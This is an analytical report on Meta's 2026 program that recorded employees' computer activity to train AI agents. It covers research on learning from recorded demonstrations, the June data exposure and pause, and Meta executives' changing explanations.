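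A company could also tell the model which demonstrators are skilled. *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) describes an experiment in which some sequences began with a marker showing whether an expert or a novice had produced the actions. The researchers expected this to help most when examples from experts alone were scarce, as they often are for specialized work. Meta could use such markers to draw on the ability of its best people while still recording everyone. However, it would have to keep some record of each demonstrator's skill, and it told employees that it would separate the data from identifying information. A broad label such as job level might be enough, but in a small team even that could identify someone.

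### Agents trained on recorded computer use

OpenCUA is a useful comparison for MCI because its annotators came from crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies, the kind of workforce that Zuckerberg thought less able than his own. The project gave them a list of about 200 applications and websites, encouraged complex tasks that used several programs, and rejected any recording with fewer than five steps. Reviewers then graded each task on how clear its goal was, how complex it was and how much variety it added. Meta's list of approved applications and websites was about as long, but the company asked employees only to carry on with their daily work.

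The main test was OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 tasks in real applications, each with a script that checks whether the agent succeeded. These were the results in 2025 when agents could take up to 100 steps:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 61.4% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 45.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 41.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 34.8% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 31.4% |
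| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, before OpenCUA's training | 5.0% |

These scores are good evidence about training, though they predate the models that companies sell now and don't show much about what agents can currently do. Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score from 5.0% to 45.0%, and the resulting model, OpenCUA-72B, scored slightly higher than Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model released the same year. Contractors' recordings were evidently good enough to help build a competitive agent. Nobody gave the same tasks to engineers at a large technology company, so their recordings might have worked better.

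The recordings were not enough by themselves, however. When Wang and colleagues trained a model directly on about 27,000 of them, it succeeded on only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. With their full method, the same number of recordings gave 18.5%. An important part of that method was the reasoning Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for each recorded step, explaining what had changed on the screen, whether the previous action had worked, and why the next one made sense. In a separate test on 17,000 recordings, training with this more reflective reasoning gave a success rate of 15.3%, compared with 11.5% for a simpler kind.

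I think of this as the main difficulty for the idea of learning from smart people by watching them.

A recorded click shows what someone decided but not why. If an experienced manager rejects an expense claim, the recording shows a click on "Reject", which would look the same if an intern had made it. OpenCUA had another AI model guess the missing reasons, so their quality depends on that model as well as on the person at the computer.

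More recordings also helped. A model trained on 7,000 recordings from Ubuntu, the operating system that OSWorld uses, scored 9.8%. The score rose to 18.5% when the researchers increased the total to 27,000, mostly by adding recordings from Windows and macOS. Skills evidently carried over from one operating system to another. Because the larger collection was also more varied, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from volume and how much from variety.

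Variety helped in the AgentNet experiment but hurt in the robot experiment, probably because the two varied different things. The robot operators did one task in different styles, which gave the model inconsistent examples of how to do it. AgentNet's annotators gave the model examples of thousands of different tasks. If this explanation is right, Meta would gain more from recording an unfamiliar job than from recording another hundred people answering email in different ways.

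### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Instead of recording people, companies can also have an existing agent attempt tasks and keep its attempts as training data. OpenCUA-72B learned partly from about 8,000 such attempts by a system built on OpenAI's o3 model, so its score does not reflect the effect of human recordings alone.

*Neural Computers* (2026) compares two kinds of synthetic recordings for training a model to simulate an interface, that is, to predict what the screen will show after each action. About 110 hours of Claude pursuing goals on a computer gave better results than roughly 1,400 hours of random exploration. The paper recommends "curated, purposeful interactions over large-scale passive data collection". MCI collected data passively on a large scale, but the employees it recorded were not clicking at random, so the finding counts only partly against it. The finding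 is stronger evidence that goals matter and that an AI agent can produce useful goal-directed recordings itself.

Reinforcement learning depends even less on demonstrators. The agent tries a task many times in a test environment, a program checks the outcome, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Because the agent practices in situations its own actions created, it gets practice recovering from its own errors. It can also discover a better method than any person showed it, which plain cloning does not reward.

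*CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of training easier for outside researchers. The platform combines 12 benchmarks for desktop, browser and mobile use, and offers more than 30,000 tasks whose outcomes a program can verify. The researchers found that both reinforcement learning and supervised training on stored examples improved models with openly available weights. The two methods work well in sequence, since demonstrations can train a model until it sometimes succeeds, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes.

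Reinforcement learning needs a reliable check, though. A program can confirm that a leave form has the right date, but it's much harder to write one that can tell whether an email to an upset customer was tactful. Recordings of capable people are probably most valuable for tasks that are hard to check in this way. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore more convincing for tasks that require judgment than for using the dropdown menus in Meta's original memo, which an agent could practice by itself.

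### Bosworth's remark about repetition

Bosworth himself raised the problem of variety in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, released on 8 July 2026. The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* quotes him as saying that variance is "far more important than a high volume of the same thing", which he said "gets collapsed into one example, basically". The article presents this as a second reason the project had faltered and says MCI was gathering too much of the same thing. Bosworth's quoted words are milder. He ranked variety above volume, but he didn't say the recordings were useless, and he gave no measurements.

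Zuckerberg probably meant that models learn more from steps they can't already predict. Once a model gives the correct action a probability of 99%, another recording of that step adds only about 0.01 to the total that training tries to reduce. A step where the correct action gets a probability of 10% adds 2.3, about 229 times as much. Most employees open their inbox every morning, and after the first few thousand examples the model has little left to learn from more recordings of this.

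His remark is compatible with Zuckerberg's claim about skill, because smart people could be better demonstrators even if Meta recorded them doing the same things too often. But it does weaken the case for MCI as Meta designed it. A smart employee's fortieth calendar invitation of the month is no more informative than anyone else's. Recordings of an employee with an unusual job may be more useful for training than recordings of a more gifted colleague whose tasks already appear many times in the data.

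The need for variety also weakens the case for compulsory participation, and Bosworth told Thompson it was why Meta had expanded its opt-outs. Kasriel's June memo had instead acknowledged employees' complaints about privacy, battery life and control, so the technical reason may have been secondary at the time. The argument is only partly sound. Losing a few hundred people who do similar work would do little to reduce the variety of the data, but losing the only five who do a certain job would reduce it more, and employees with sensitive or unusual work had some of the strongest reasons to opt out.

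Bosworth seems to have been more enthusiastic in another interview dated the same day, with Alex Kantrowitz of the Big Technology podcast. According to the summary published with Kantrowitz's *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (2026), he defended the use of employee data as "genius" for capturing long-tail behavior, the many things people do only rarely. The summary quotes only that one word, so it's weaker evidence than his words to Thompson. The two positions are compatible, since rare actions add variety. But nobody knows in advance when an employee will do something rare, so to catch those moments by passive recording, Meta would have to capture a lot of routine work, along with any private material on the screen, and store it at least until it had decided what to keep.

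## The exposed data and the announcement of the pause

Some of the data Meta had stored from its employees' computers was accessible to everyone at the company. Meta discovered this on Thursday 18 June 2026, but its fix did not last. On Monday 22 June an employee filed a formal incident report, coworkers posted angry comments on internal forums, and Meta told reporters and staff that it was pausing MCI. The company said it had no sign that anyone had looked at the data improperly, but it was still investigating.

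### From 18 to 22 June

Kasriel, who had announced the new privacy controls earlier in the month, told staff on 22 June that Meta had discovered the problem on 18 June and addressed it within four hours, according to *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026). The first fix did not hold, and Meta had to lock down access further.

Meta responded in four hours, but the data could already have been open for any part of the two months since the recording began. It is also unclear when the exposure ended, because some of the data stayed open, or opened again, after the first fix.

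The day after the discovery was Juneteenth, a US federal holiday, and a weekend followed, so fewer people than usual were probably at work to notice that the fix had failed. On Monday an employee filed an SEV, Meta's term for an internal report of a security or reliability incident. Paul and Singh reported for Reuters that day that Meta's decision to pause the program came after this filing. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) credits a Meta engineer with discovering that the data was accessible across the company. That engineer may have found the original problem on 18 June, or noticed on Monday that it had come back.

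Meta therefore went on recording for four days after it learned of the exposure. It could defend this if it believed it had solved the problem. But it was still investigating the exposure after the pause began, so on 18 June it can't have been sure that new recordings wouldn't end up in the same place. By Monday the fix had failed, and employees across the company were reading about it. Either could have prompted the pause.

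In *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up*, Landymore collects employees' posts from reporting by Business Insider and WIRED. One employee wrote in an internal group on Monday, "I am incensed." Someone shared a picture of Jim Halpert, from the television comedy *The Office*, with a sign that read "0 days since our last nonsense". Another employee saw no evidence of malicious access but found it "super frustrating" that Meta had not locked the data down as it originally promised.

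Ticong reports that a former employee involved in the earlier opposition to MCI called the lapse "a mess" and said workers had warned the leadership about risks to both employee and customer data. The petition's organizers had certainly warned about the risk to employees. The same design also puts customer data at risk, since some Meta employees have users' or advertisers' information on their screens, but the published descriptions of the exposed data don't mention customers.

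Bosworth, who had earlier promised that MCI's data would be "tightly controlled", replied to some of the posts. He admitted that Meta had not implemented the program to the standards in its privacy review. This admission went further than the company's statement to the press.

### The severity grade

Tom's Hardware and Quartz (2026) both report that Meta rated this incident a SEV 2 on a scale from 0, the most severe, to 5. SEV 2 is therefore the third-highest of six grades, though Ynetnews' *Meta's AI employee surveillance backfires, exposing workers' sensitive data* calls it the second-highest, probably because the writer assumed that the scale starts at 1. Paul and Singh describe a SEV as a "high-priority" report, which fits this incident, but the scale presumably covers minor faults as well.

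Technology companies generally use such grades to decide how fast engineers must respond and which managers to tell. Someone usually has to choose the grade before anyone knows the full extent of the damage, and can change it later. A SEV 2 therefore shows that Meta took the exposure seriously, but it doesn't measure the harm. Meta also uses the scale for reliability problems, so an outage that took Facebook offline for a few hours might well get a more severe grade than this one, even if it exposed no data.

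### How an access setting opens a table to everyone

Ynetnews attributes the incident to a failure of permissions in Meta's database systems. Meta keeps much of its internal data in Hive tables, which are like large spreadsheets that employees search by writing queries. Each table has settings that determine who can read it. In systems like this, the settings usually specify groups, such as five engineers on a project or all employees, because listing thousands of people individually would be impractical. If someone gives access to all employees, or saves a table in a workspace that is open to all staff by default, anyone at the company can read it.

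Access that is too wide is easy to miss because everyone's queries work and nobody has a reason to check the settings. When an engineer makes access too narrow, a colleague's query fails and the colleague complains.

Copies make access harder to restrict. Suppose that only five engineers can read the raw recordings. One of them needs a smaller set for an experiment, so she copies everything employees typed into AI tools during one week into a new table in a shared workspace. That table contains her coworkers' exact words, but it may take its access settings from the workspace instead of the original table. If a colleague then builds a third table from the second, restricting access to the second doesn't restrict access to the third.

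Bosworth later gave an account similar to the first part of this example. In his interview with Thompson, filmed in late June, he said that only a handful of people could reach the data, but that a researcher "working downstream" had put it where it didn't belong, The Next Web reports. He added that the data had been transformed by then. If he was right, Meta may have kept its June promise to restrict the raw data to a few engineers, even though the whole company could read material taken from it. A forgotten copy would also explain why the first fix failed, but that is a guess, because Kasriel's published remarks don't include a technical reason.

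According to the disputed log-file analysis, MCI lacked encryption, but encryption would probably not have helped much. The problem in June was with the permissions that let users read tables, and a database normally decrypts its contents for any user who has them. Ordinary encryption of stored data protects against a thief who copies the disks.

### What was in the tables

Reuters reviewed internal documentation of the incident, which contained a short list of the exposed data. Paul and Singh quote the whole of it, and it has four parts:

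- "full prompts and transcriptions", where the prompts are instructions that employees typed into AI tools, according to Landymore
- "private conversations"
- "people & performance data", which presumably means personnel records and assessments of employees' work
- "DSS sensitivity ratings (1-4)"

The last item is the hardest to interpret. Neither Reuters nor Ticong explains the abbreviation, and Ticong notes that the documentation did not spell out every category. The ratings probably label how sensitive each piece of data is. The employee who wrote the list may have meant only that the labels were visible, which would matter little, or that the tables included data from all four levels, which would be much worse.

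The description of the prompts as "full" is awkward for Meta because Kasriel had promised in a June memo that summaries would replace exact words. The tables could have contained complete prompts because MCI recorded them before that change, or because Meta had not yet finished making it. The change may also never have covered prompts to AI tools, which Meta had good reason to want in full if it was training agents to carry out such instructions.

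Some of the exposed private conversations may have included employees abroad, whose own computers Meta never recorded. Any such employees would have had even less opportunity to protect themselves, since the 30-minute stop worked only on the computer of the person who used it.

The exposed performance data isn't evidence that Meta broke its promise not to use MCI to assess employees. If a manager wrote a review on a recorded laptop, the program would have captured the text regardless of how Meta intended to use it. But the promise covered only Meta's use of the data, and the exposure created a separate risk that coworkers could read one another's reviews. In the month after the layoffs, employees had particular reason to care who could see their reviews.

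Some news reports add tax and medical records to the list of exposed data, almost certainly because they misread an employee's comment on the SEV. The employee wrote, "I have accessed both personal tax and medical information through my work computer", and added that many thousands of others had done the same. The employee was describing what people had opened on computers that MCI recorded, and was asking for a deeper investigation into whether Meta had filtered out such material as it had promised. Quartz lists personal tax and medical records among the exposed information, based on "one employee's account", but Ticong says there was no confirmation that the exposed records included these details. Reuters corrected its sentence introducing the comment, changing "document said" to "documentation showed", which makes it slightly clearer that the words came from an employee in the discussion.

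The employee's concern was still reasonable, because MCI could have captured a tax form or a test result that someone opened at work. Business Standard reported that employees had also worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. None of these is on the list Reuters quotes, but "private conversations" is a broad category that could include almost anything one person sends another.

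The exposure reportedly involved about 45,000 Hive tables. Ynetnews uses the figure for Meta's database systems in general, but it more likely counts the tables involved in the incident, since a company of Meta's size probably has far more. Either way, the figure is a poor measure of how much private data was exposed, because one table can contain a dozen rows or several billion, and engineers often create many tables from the same records. The number of employees whose data was in the tables would be more informative, but it does not appear in the published accounts.

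Meta publicly confirmed much less than the incident documentation contained. It acknowledged investigating a data security problem and pausing MCI, and Kasriel admitted to staff that Meta had needed two attempts to close off access. SQ Magazine reports that more employees could access the data than Meta had intended, and GMX's *Meta pauses employee tracking programme after privacy concerns* says that "some of the collected data may have been accessible" across the company. Tracy Clayton, the spokesperson, neither confirmed nor disputed the list of exposed data in the press statement.

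The agreement among articles about the incident adds little evidence, because most of them repeat Business Insider, which saw screenshots of internal posts, or Reuters and WIRED. The list of exposed data is fairly reliable, since an employee wrote it for colleagues who could check it and Reuters reviewed the documentation. But it was a first description of the problem, and the employee may not have examined every table.

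### Whether anyone looked at the data

Meta had roughly 70,000 employees after the May layoffs. If the setting covered all staff, as documents that Reuters reviewed indicate, about that many people had permission to read the tables.

Far fewer employees probably looked at the data than could have. They would have needed to know how to query Hive and to find these tables among all the others. At least one person must have looked at the data, or a description of it, to report what it contained. Once the SEV was circulating, many more people knew the tables existed, so closing any that were still open would have become urgent.

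Clayton said Meta had "no indication at this time that any data was improperly accessed", which is weaker than a finding that nobody had read it. Clayton gave the statement on the day of the SEV, before the investigation was complete, and the word "improperly" means the statement does not rule out employees having opened the tables for their work. The employee who saw no evidence of malicious access may not have had the records needed to check, so that account supports Meta's statement only slightly.

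Large data stores commonly log who ran each query and when. If Meta had such logs for these tables, going back to the day the data became open, its investigators could have counted the people who read the data and asked them why. They would also have needed to check for copies, since the original table's log would not record anyone reading a copy saved elsewhere.

Employees could suffer some harm even if no coworker had read their messages. They had written private messages without knowing that coworkers could read them, and for at least several days they couldn't find out who had. Tom's Hardware describes the incident as internal mismanagement of data, not an external hack, which fits what Meta and its employees said. It would be wrong to call it a theft or to say that Meta's staff read one another's messages.

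### How Meta announced the pause

Business Insider first reported the pause, according to Paul and Singh. Clayton confirmed it to reporters on Monday 22 June. Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* pointed out that the company was acting because of the leak, not because of employees' objections or the possibility that MCI broke privacy laws. Kasriel told staff the same day that Meta would turn MCI back on only when it was confident in its data protection.

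A source told Reuters that MCI was still running on Monday afternoon, after news of the pause came out. Meta's spokesperson said the pause was "rolling out" and would take time to reach everyone. This is plausible, because MCI ran on a very large number of laptops and a company usually has to send a software change to each one. Until the change reached an employee's laptop, MCI could still record what they did, including any angry comments they posted about the pause on an internal forum.

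Meta would not tell Reuters how long the pause would last. It announced the pause during an investigation, so staff learned that employee data had been accessible within the company before anyone could tell them whose data it was or who had seen it.

The petition against MCI continued to gain support, reaching more than 1,800 signatures according to a September article in Business Standard. After the June concessions, employees opposed to the program had demanded that Meta scrap it "entirely, immediately, forever". The suspension met only the first part of that demand, stopping the whole program while it lasted.

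### Who took the decision

No published account names the person who decided to pause MCI. Clayton announced the pause to the press and Kasriel explained it to staff. Both used "we", which could refer to Kasriel's division or to Meta as a whole.

Kasriel could plausibly have ordered the pause. He had changed MCI's rules three weeks earlier, and he set the condition for turning it back on. But Meta had defended the program at the highest level, so Kasriel, a vice president, could equally have been passing on a decision by Wang, Bosworth or Zuckerberg. Bosworth told Thompson that the company was "locking the whole thing down", but didn't say who had given the order.

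No direct evidence shows that Zuckerberg took part in the decision to pause the program, and the reports on the pause do not quote him about it. He could have discussed it on 2 July, when he and Bosworth both spoke at a company town hall. Aaj News' *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026), a Reuters report based on a recording, quotes Zuckerberg on the layoffs, the reorganization and the slow progress of AI agents. It was Bosworth who told staff about the review of the MCI incident.

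Zuckerberg probably knew about the pause and accepted it, since he was the chief executive, had defended the program in person and could have overruled anyone who suspended it. This is an inference from his position, and it doesn't establish whether he ordered the pause or heard about it only after Kasriel's team had acted.

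## How Meta's leaders explained the decision

Meta said it paused MCI because it had to investigate how employee data had become accessible to the whole company. Over the next ten days, its executives changed their account of what had gone wrong, moving the blame further and further from the program's design.

Bosworth gave most of these explanations. The public heard them out of order, because The Atlantic released its interview with him more than a week after he recorded it. In the order they were given, the explanations were:

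| Date | Speaker and audience | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | Clayton, to the press | The program has privacy safeguards, Meta has no sign of improper access, and it is pausing MCI to investigate |
| 22 June | Bosworth, to staff | The implementation fell short of the standards in the privacy review |
| Late June, released 8 July | Bosworth, to The Atlantic | A researcher put data in the wrong place, and there was no breach |
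| 2 July | Bosworth, to staff | A review indicated that no employee data had gone into AI training |

### Clayton's statement to the press

Clayton first told WIRED on 22 June that Meta was investigating a security issue, had designed the program carefully, and had no indication of improper access. He did not mention a pause. In an updated version of the story, WIRED reported that he added, while the article was being published, that Meta was pausing the data collection indefinitely. His new statement repeated the earlier assurances almost word for word and ended with "we're pausing it while we investigate". *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (Rollet and Dixit, 2026) quotes this longer version.

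Meta probably decided on the pause between the two statements. A spokesperson who already knew about it would have had good reason to mention it, since it was the company's most reassuring news. He may instead have known and been waiting for permission to announce it. Either way, Meta was in a hurry, because it told WIRED about the pause before it told its employees, some of whom were shocked, according to *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*.

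The new ending did not fit well with the rest of the statement. If the safeguards were sound and nobody had looked at the data improperly, Meta had little reason to stop recording. Clayton did not name a problem that would explain the decision.

### Bosworth's post about the privacy review

In an internal post the same day, Bosworth acknowledged to employees that MCI's implementation had fallen short of the standards in its privacy review, and said Meta would share what it learned from the incident.

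In April he had used that review to reassure people, telling an employee who asked about it that the project had "completed a privacy review", Platformer reported. On 2 July he told staff that the software had gone through privacy, legal and other reviews before launch, according to Newsquawk's *Meta (META) CEO Zuckerberg says in internal town hall*.

Reviewers usually approve a plan, which might specify who can read the data and where engineers may store it, and other people then build the system. If nobody checks the finished system against the plan, or checks again when a researcher copies the data, the company can pass its review and still break the review's rules.

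That also answers employees who asked on internal forums on 22 June how Meta's privacy reviews had failed to prevent the exposure. If Bosworth was right, the standards were adequate and Meta did not meet them. But in that case, employees could learn from the completed review only what Meta intended to do with their data. Kasriel made a similar mistake in his memo of 2 June, 16 days before Meta found the exposure. Paul reported that Kasriel based his confidence in the program's protections partly on the "several layers of risk review" it had passed.

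Clayton defended the design, while Bosworth admitted a failure to carry it out, so they did not strictly contradict each other.

### The interview with The Atlantic

Bosworth was more specific in late June, when he told Thompson that a researcher had put the data, in a transformed state, in the wrong place. He also called the data "quite secure" and said Meta did not suspect foul play, according to Business Insider's *Meta paused AI training on employee keystrokes*.

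This is the most detailed explanation anyone at Meta has given publicly, and it is plausible. It also fits Bosworth's post of 22 June, because a program that met strict standards would have made it hard for one researcher to open employees' data to the whole company. The researcher made the mistake, and weak controls allowed it to expose the data. In the published excerpts from the interview, though, Bosworth talks only about the researcher.

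He also did not explain how one person could have misplaced data across 45,000 tables, or why Meta's first fix had failed.

His description of the data as "transformed" does not establish that identifying details were removed, because engineers use the word for anything from removing people's names to changing a file's format. The incident documentation listed "full prompts" and "private conversations" among the exposed data, so Meta's processing of the recordings had apparently left some of the text readable.

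When Bosworth said "there was no breach here", he seems to have meant that nobody had broken in from outside. No evidence contradicts that, but the word often has a wider meaning. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes accidental disclosure and unauthorized access, even without an outside attacker. MCI is known to have captured messages from European employees, so the GDPR definition could matter to Meta if the exposed conversations included any of them.

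Some of his other recollections in the interview were inaccurate. According to The Next Web, he told Thompson that Meta had expanded its opt-outs "a couple of weeks" after launch and that employees could use an "infinite pause". But Kasriel's memo came six weeks after launch and introduced the 30-minute stop. The summary of Bosworth's podcast interview with Kantrowitz, *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, also lists a 30-minute break. He may have been thinking of the exemptions, which had no time limit. His account of the researcher is still the best one available, but he was speaking from memory while the investigation was under way, so the details could be wrong.

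### Whether the data went into AI training

On 2 July, Bosworth told the company town hall that a review of the incident indicated no employee data had gone into AI training. The finding was provisional because Meta had not finished the review. Reuters based its report, carried by The Jerusalem Post, on a recording of the meeting.

It matters because data is much harder to remove from a model than from a table. An engineer can delete a table or restrict access to it, but a model trained on someone's messages may be able to reproduce parts of them, and the only sure remedy is to retrain it without them. If Bosworth was right, Meta could still prevent this. However, the finding did not help employees who wanted to know whether coworkers had read their messages.

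Meta recorded its staff for two months and trained nothing on the results, though training was the program's whole purpose. This may be because raw recordings need a lot of preparation and two months is not long for a new program. The researcher in Bosworth's account may have been doing some of this preparation.

The published reports paraphrase Bosworth on this point, so the scope of his statement is unclear. He might have meant that no MCI data had gone into any model, that none had gone into models Meta planned to release (leaving out small experiments), or that none of the data in the exposed tables had gone into a model. An employee would probably have understood him in the first and broadest sense.

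In September, Business Standard reported that Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had ultimately trained AI models on it. This appears to conflict with what Bosworth said, but he was speaking to staff at an internal meeting, and the public knows about his remark only because Reuters heard the recording. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment that day. Meta could therefore have told its employees that the data was unused without giving the public an explanation. Alternatively, Business Standard, whose short article relied mainly on Business Insider's reporting, may have overlooked the July statement.

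Bosworth's statement is the stronger evidence because he was in a position to know, and Business Standard did not report that Meta had used the data, only that the company had given no explanation. But he had a strong interest in reassuring an angry workforce, and nobody outside Meta has been able to check the finding. Meta had probably not used employee data to train its main models by early July, but the evidence does not support a firmer conclusion.

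His finding also could not cover any later use of the recordings. Wang told the same town hall that Meta was training its next model, code-named Watermelon, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned*. Meta already had two months of recordings when the pause stopped new ones. A written account of the review could show whether Meta has used any of them since.

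### What Zuckerberg said on 2 July

Zuckerberg does not appear to have explained the pause in public, and the reports of the 2 July meeting do not quote him on it. At the meeting, he said the restructuring had not been as "clean" as it could have been, and that AI agents had improved more slowly since the spring than executives had expected. He added that Meta's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet", though he expected more significant benefits within three to six months.

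He said that when executives planned the changes in January and February, Meta's "top people" were worried that the company would adapt too slowly. They were also "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Wang later wrote on X that Zuckerberg had been talking about progress across the industry, not at Meta in particular. The mention of Claude Code somewhat supports this, since the optimism had come partly from a competitor's product. But Zuckerberg's remark about unfulfilled bets was about Meta's own reorganization, so Wang's explanation fits only part of what Zuckerberg said.

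Zuckerberg did not connect the remarks about agents with the pause in any published quotation, although MCI was meant to train agents and Bosworth discussed it at the same meeting. Disappointing progress on agents would also be a poor reason to stop collecting the data. If Zuckerberg still believed that agents learn from watching skilled people, slow progress would give him more reason to want the recordings.

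Zuckerberg's apology in June was about the layoffs and reassignments, not the exposure. *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'* (Small, 2026) describes a memo in which he wrote that the company had "made mistakes and will almost certainly make more". The article appeared on 15 June, three days before Meta discovered the exposure.

### The security failure as the reason

Meta announced the pause within hours of the SEV, which fits its explanation well. Engadget also treated the leak as the cause.

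But Meta had known about the exposure since Thursday and had kept recording. Before Clayton mentioned any pause, sources at the company also told WIRED that Meta had marked the incident as closed. If engineers had already shut off access to the tables, stopping new recordings would not further protect the data in them.

The best answer to this objection is that the first fix failed, which gave Meta more reason to doubt a second one and to worry about where new recordings would end up.

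Rollet and Dixit note that a Meta AI agent had caused a severe incident in March and that a flaw in the company's AI chatbot had let people hijack Instagram accounts in May. After these failures, Meta could not easily present a third as a small technical fault.

### Employee pressure as the reason

Other outlets gave the protests more credit. Eastern Eye's headline was *Meta pauses AI tracking programme after employee backlash over workplace surveillance*, and Business Standard lists employees' resistance alongside the leak. The BBC's *Meta halts worker tracking for AI training due to privacy fears* attributes the decision to the exposed data but adds that it followed "weeks of blow-back". None of these articles quotes anyone involved in the decision saying the protests caused it. The "after" in Eastern Eye's headline only gives the order of events, and the pause followed both the protests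 and the leak.

The petition was probably not enough to stop MCI. The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) describes employees distributing flyers for the petition on 12 May, but three weeks later they had won only the 30-minute stop and a chance to request an exemption. DIGIT called these changes a retreat that seemed intended to preserve the program. Meta then kept recording for almost three more weeks.

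The protest on 22 June differed from earlier ones because employees now had proof that Meta could lose control of the data. Critical comments filled the internal forums, and reporters obtained documents about the incident the same day. This could explain why Meta stopped the whole program instead of quietly repairing the permissions and carrying on. The publicity may have mattered as much as the comments, since Clayton changed his position while WIRED was publishing its story.

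Meta's leaders were also trying to repair relations with staff that month. Bosworth had said at an internal meeting that morale was "probably one of the worst it's ever been." Zuckerberg promised in his June memo that there would be no more company-wide layoffs that year and that budgets for offsites and corporate events would grow. Keeping MCI running through a privacy scandal would have undone some of this effort.

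The best evidence that employees' objections mattered came ten days later, when Bosworth promised that any restart would be opt-in. If security had been Meta's only concern, it could have repaired the access controls and gone back to the old rules. The promise suggests that Meta no longer thought it could simply resume, though it does not prove that the protests caused the pause.

### The low value of the data as the reason

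The main evidence for this explanation is Bosworth's remark to Thompson that MCI was collecting too much of the same thing, but he gave that as the reason for expanding the opt-outs, not for the pause. The timing doesn't support the explanation either, because the data was presumably just as repetitive the week before, and nothing published suggests that Meta learned anything new about its quality on 22 June.

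His other statements count against it. He called the use of employee data "genius" on Kantrowitz's podcast, and on 2 July he told staff that people who were comfortable with MCI could contribute to a "great human survey". Meta also left open a restart, which it would have had little reason to do if the recordings were worthless. If no employee data had gone into training, Meta had not yet tested the recordings' value in the most direct way, by training a model on them and measuring the improvement.

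If MCI had little value to Meta, that might still have made the pause easier to accept. On the same podcast, Bosworth said that Meta had "all the compute and data we need" to build competitive models. He was speaking generally and had reason to sound confident, but a company that believed this could go without MCI for a few months.

The security failure is therefore the most likely trigger, because it is the only one of the three explanations that accounts for when the pause happened. Employee pressure probably affected how far Meta went, and it may have prevented the company from fixing the failure quietly. The two causes are hard to separate, since much of the anger on 22 June was about the security failure.

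### The employees' reply

Employees who had opposed MCI replied that they had warned Meta this could happen. In their petition, they had said that collecting the data created risks "including the potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure". A former employee who had actively opposed MCI told WIRED that when workers raised such concerns, "leadership doubled down".

The record mostly supports them, since Meta lost control of some of the data within two months. They did not predict that a researcher would misplace a copy, but their argument did not depend on how the data would get out. The former employee went a little too far in adding that the leadership had failed to acknowledge the risks. In his June memo, Kasriel acknowledged concerns about personal data and promised tighter access to the raw recordings. He also insisted that the original protections were sound, but Bosworth's post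 later made that claim hard to defend.

For some employees, investigating the misplaced data and improving security would not have been enough. One told the BBC that many technical staff were open to helping improve Meta's models, but that people were angry because the tracking "was forced on us, there was no consent".

Others asked on the forums whether everyone whose data might have been exposed could attend the meeting about what had gone wrong.

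## What the pause covers and the terms for a restart

Meta stopped making new recordings when it paused the program. It also restricted access to existing recordings, but it has not promised to keep them out of AI training or said whether it will delete them. Bosworth has told employees that if MCI returns, it will record only the computers of people who opt in. As of early December 2026, there was no news that Meta had restarted or cancelled the program.

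### What stopped in June

Meta suspended the recording for everyone, including employees whose data was not in the exposed tables. It has not said when the last laptop stopped recording, or whether it removed the software or only switched it off. If the employee who analyzed MCI's log files was right that Meta had attached the program to its existing data-security software, the security software is probably still running. Meta's ordinary policies also still allow it to inspect activity on company hardware. So the pause stopped recording for AI training, but probably not Meta's general monitoring of work computers.

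Access to the stored data is less clear. Kasriel said Meta had locked it down further after the first fix failed. Bosworth's phrase "locking the whole thing down" could refer to the recording, the stored data, or both. Neither said who can still read the data. Investigators presumably can, since they need to examine the tables, but it is unclear whether the researchers who were preparing the data for training kept their access.

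Bosworth found that Meta had not trained on any employee data, but no published statement from the company rules out training on the recordings later. In April, Stone promised that Meta would use the data only to train models. Meta could therefore train a model on the recordings from April to June without breaking that promise, even though most of the people in them had no way to refuse.

Meta has not said whether it will keep or delete the recordings. The Next Web called this "the harder question" that Bosworth left unanswered in his July interview. Meta has a good reason to keep them until investigators finish, because they may need the tables to trace who copied what. Meta says it can't delete one person's records because the data is "dissociated" from identifying information, as Paul and Sterling reported, but it could still delete the whole collection.

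### What Meta went on doing

Meta's employees continued to produce training data in other ways. FutureSearch's *What happens when a big tech firm re-assigns thousands of engineers*, a set of forecasts from June 2026, describes a unit of roughly 6,500 engineers and product managers whom Meta had reassigned without giving them a choice. They write coding problems and the tests that check the answers, and they grade code written by AI. The headcount comes mostly from anonymous employees, and Meta hasn't published its own. But in August the company told Reuters that it had been moving staff into priority areas such as producing training data, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reports that executives let some of the reassigned engineers return to their old teams.

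This work is closer than MCI was to Zuckerberg's example of strong engineers solving tasks to teach a model to code. It also carries much less privacy risk, because an engineer who writes a coding problem knows exactly what Meta will receive. Meta could therefore keep acting on his argument about smart people while MCI was paused.

Meta also kept building agents. On the day of the July town hall, Wang wrote that an update to Muse Spark, the model Meta released in April, would soon bring major improvements in coding and agentic work, The Decoder reports. By June, at least 11 Meta units had reorganized into "pods" of three to five people. Meta planned for "agent-assisted analysis" to set the pods' daily priorities and for unspecified "AI systems" to help each unit head oversee 30 to 50 people.

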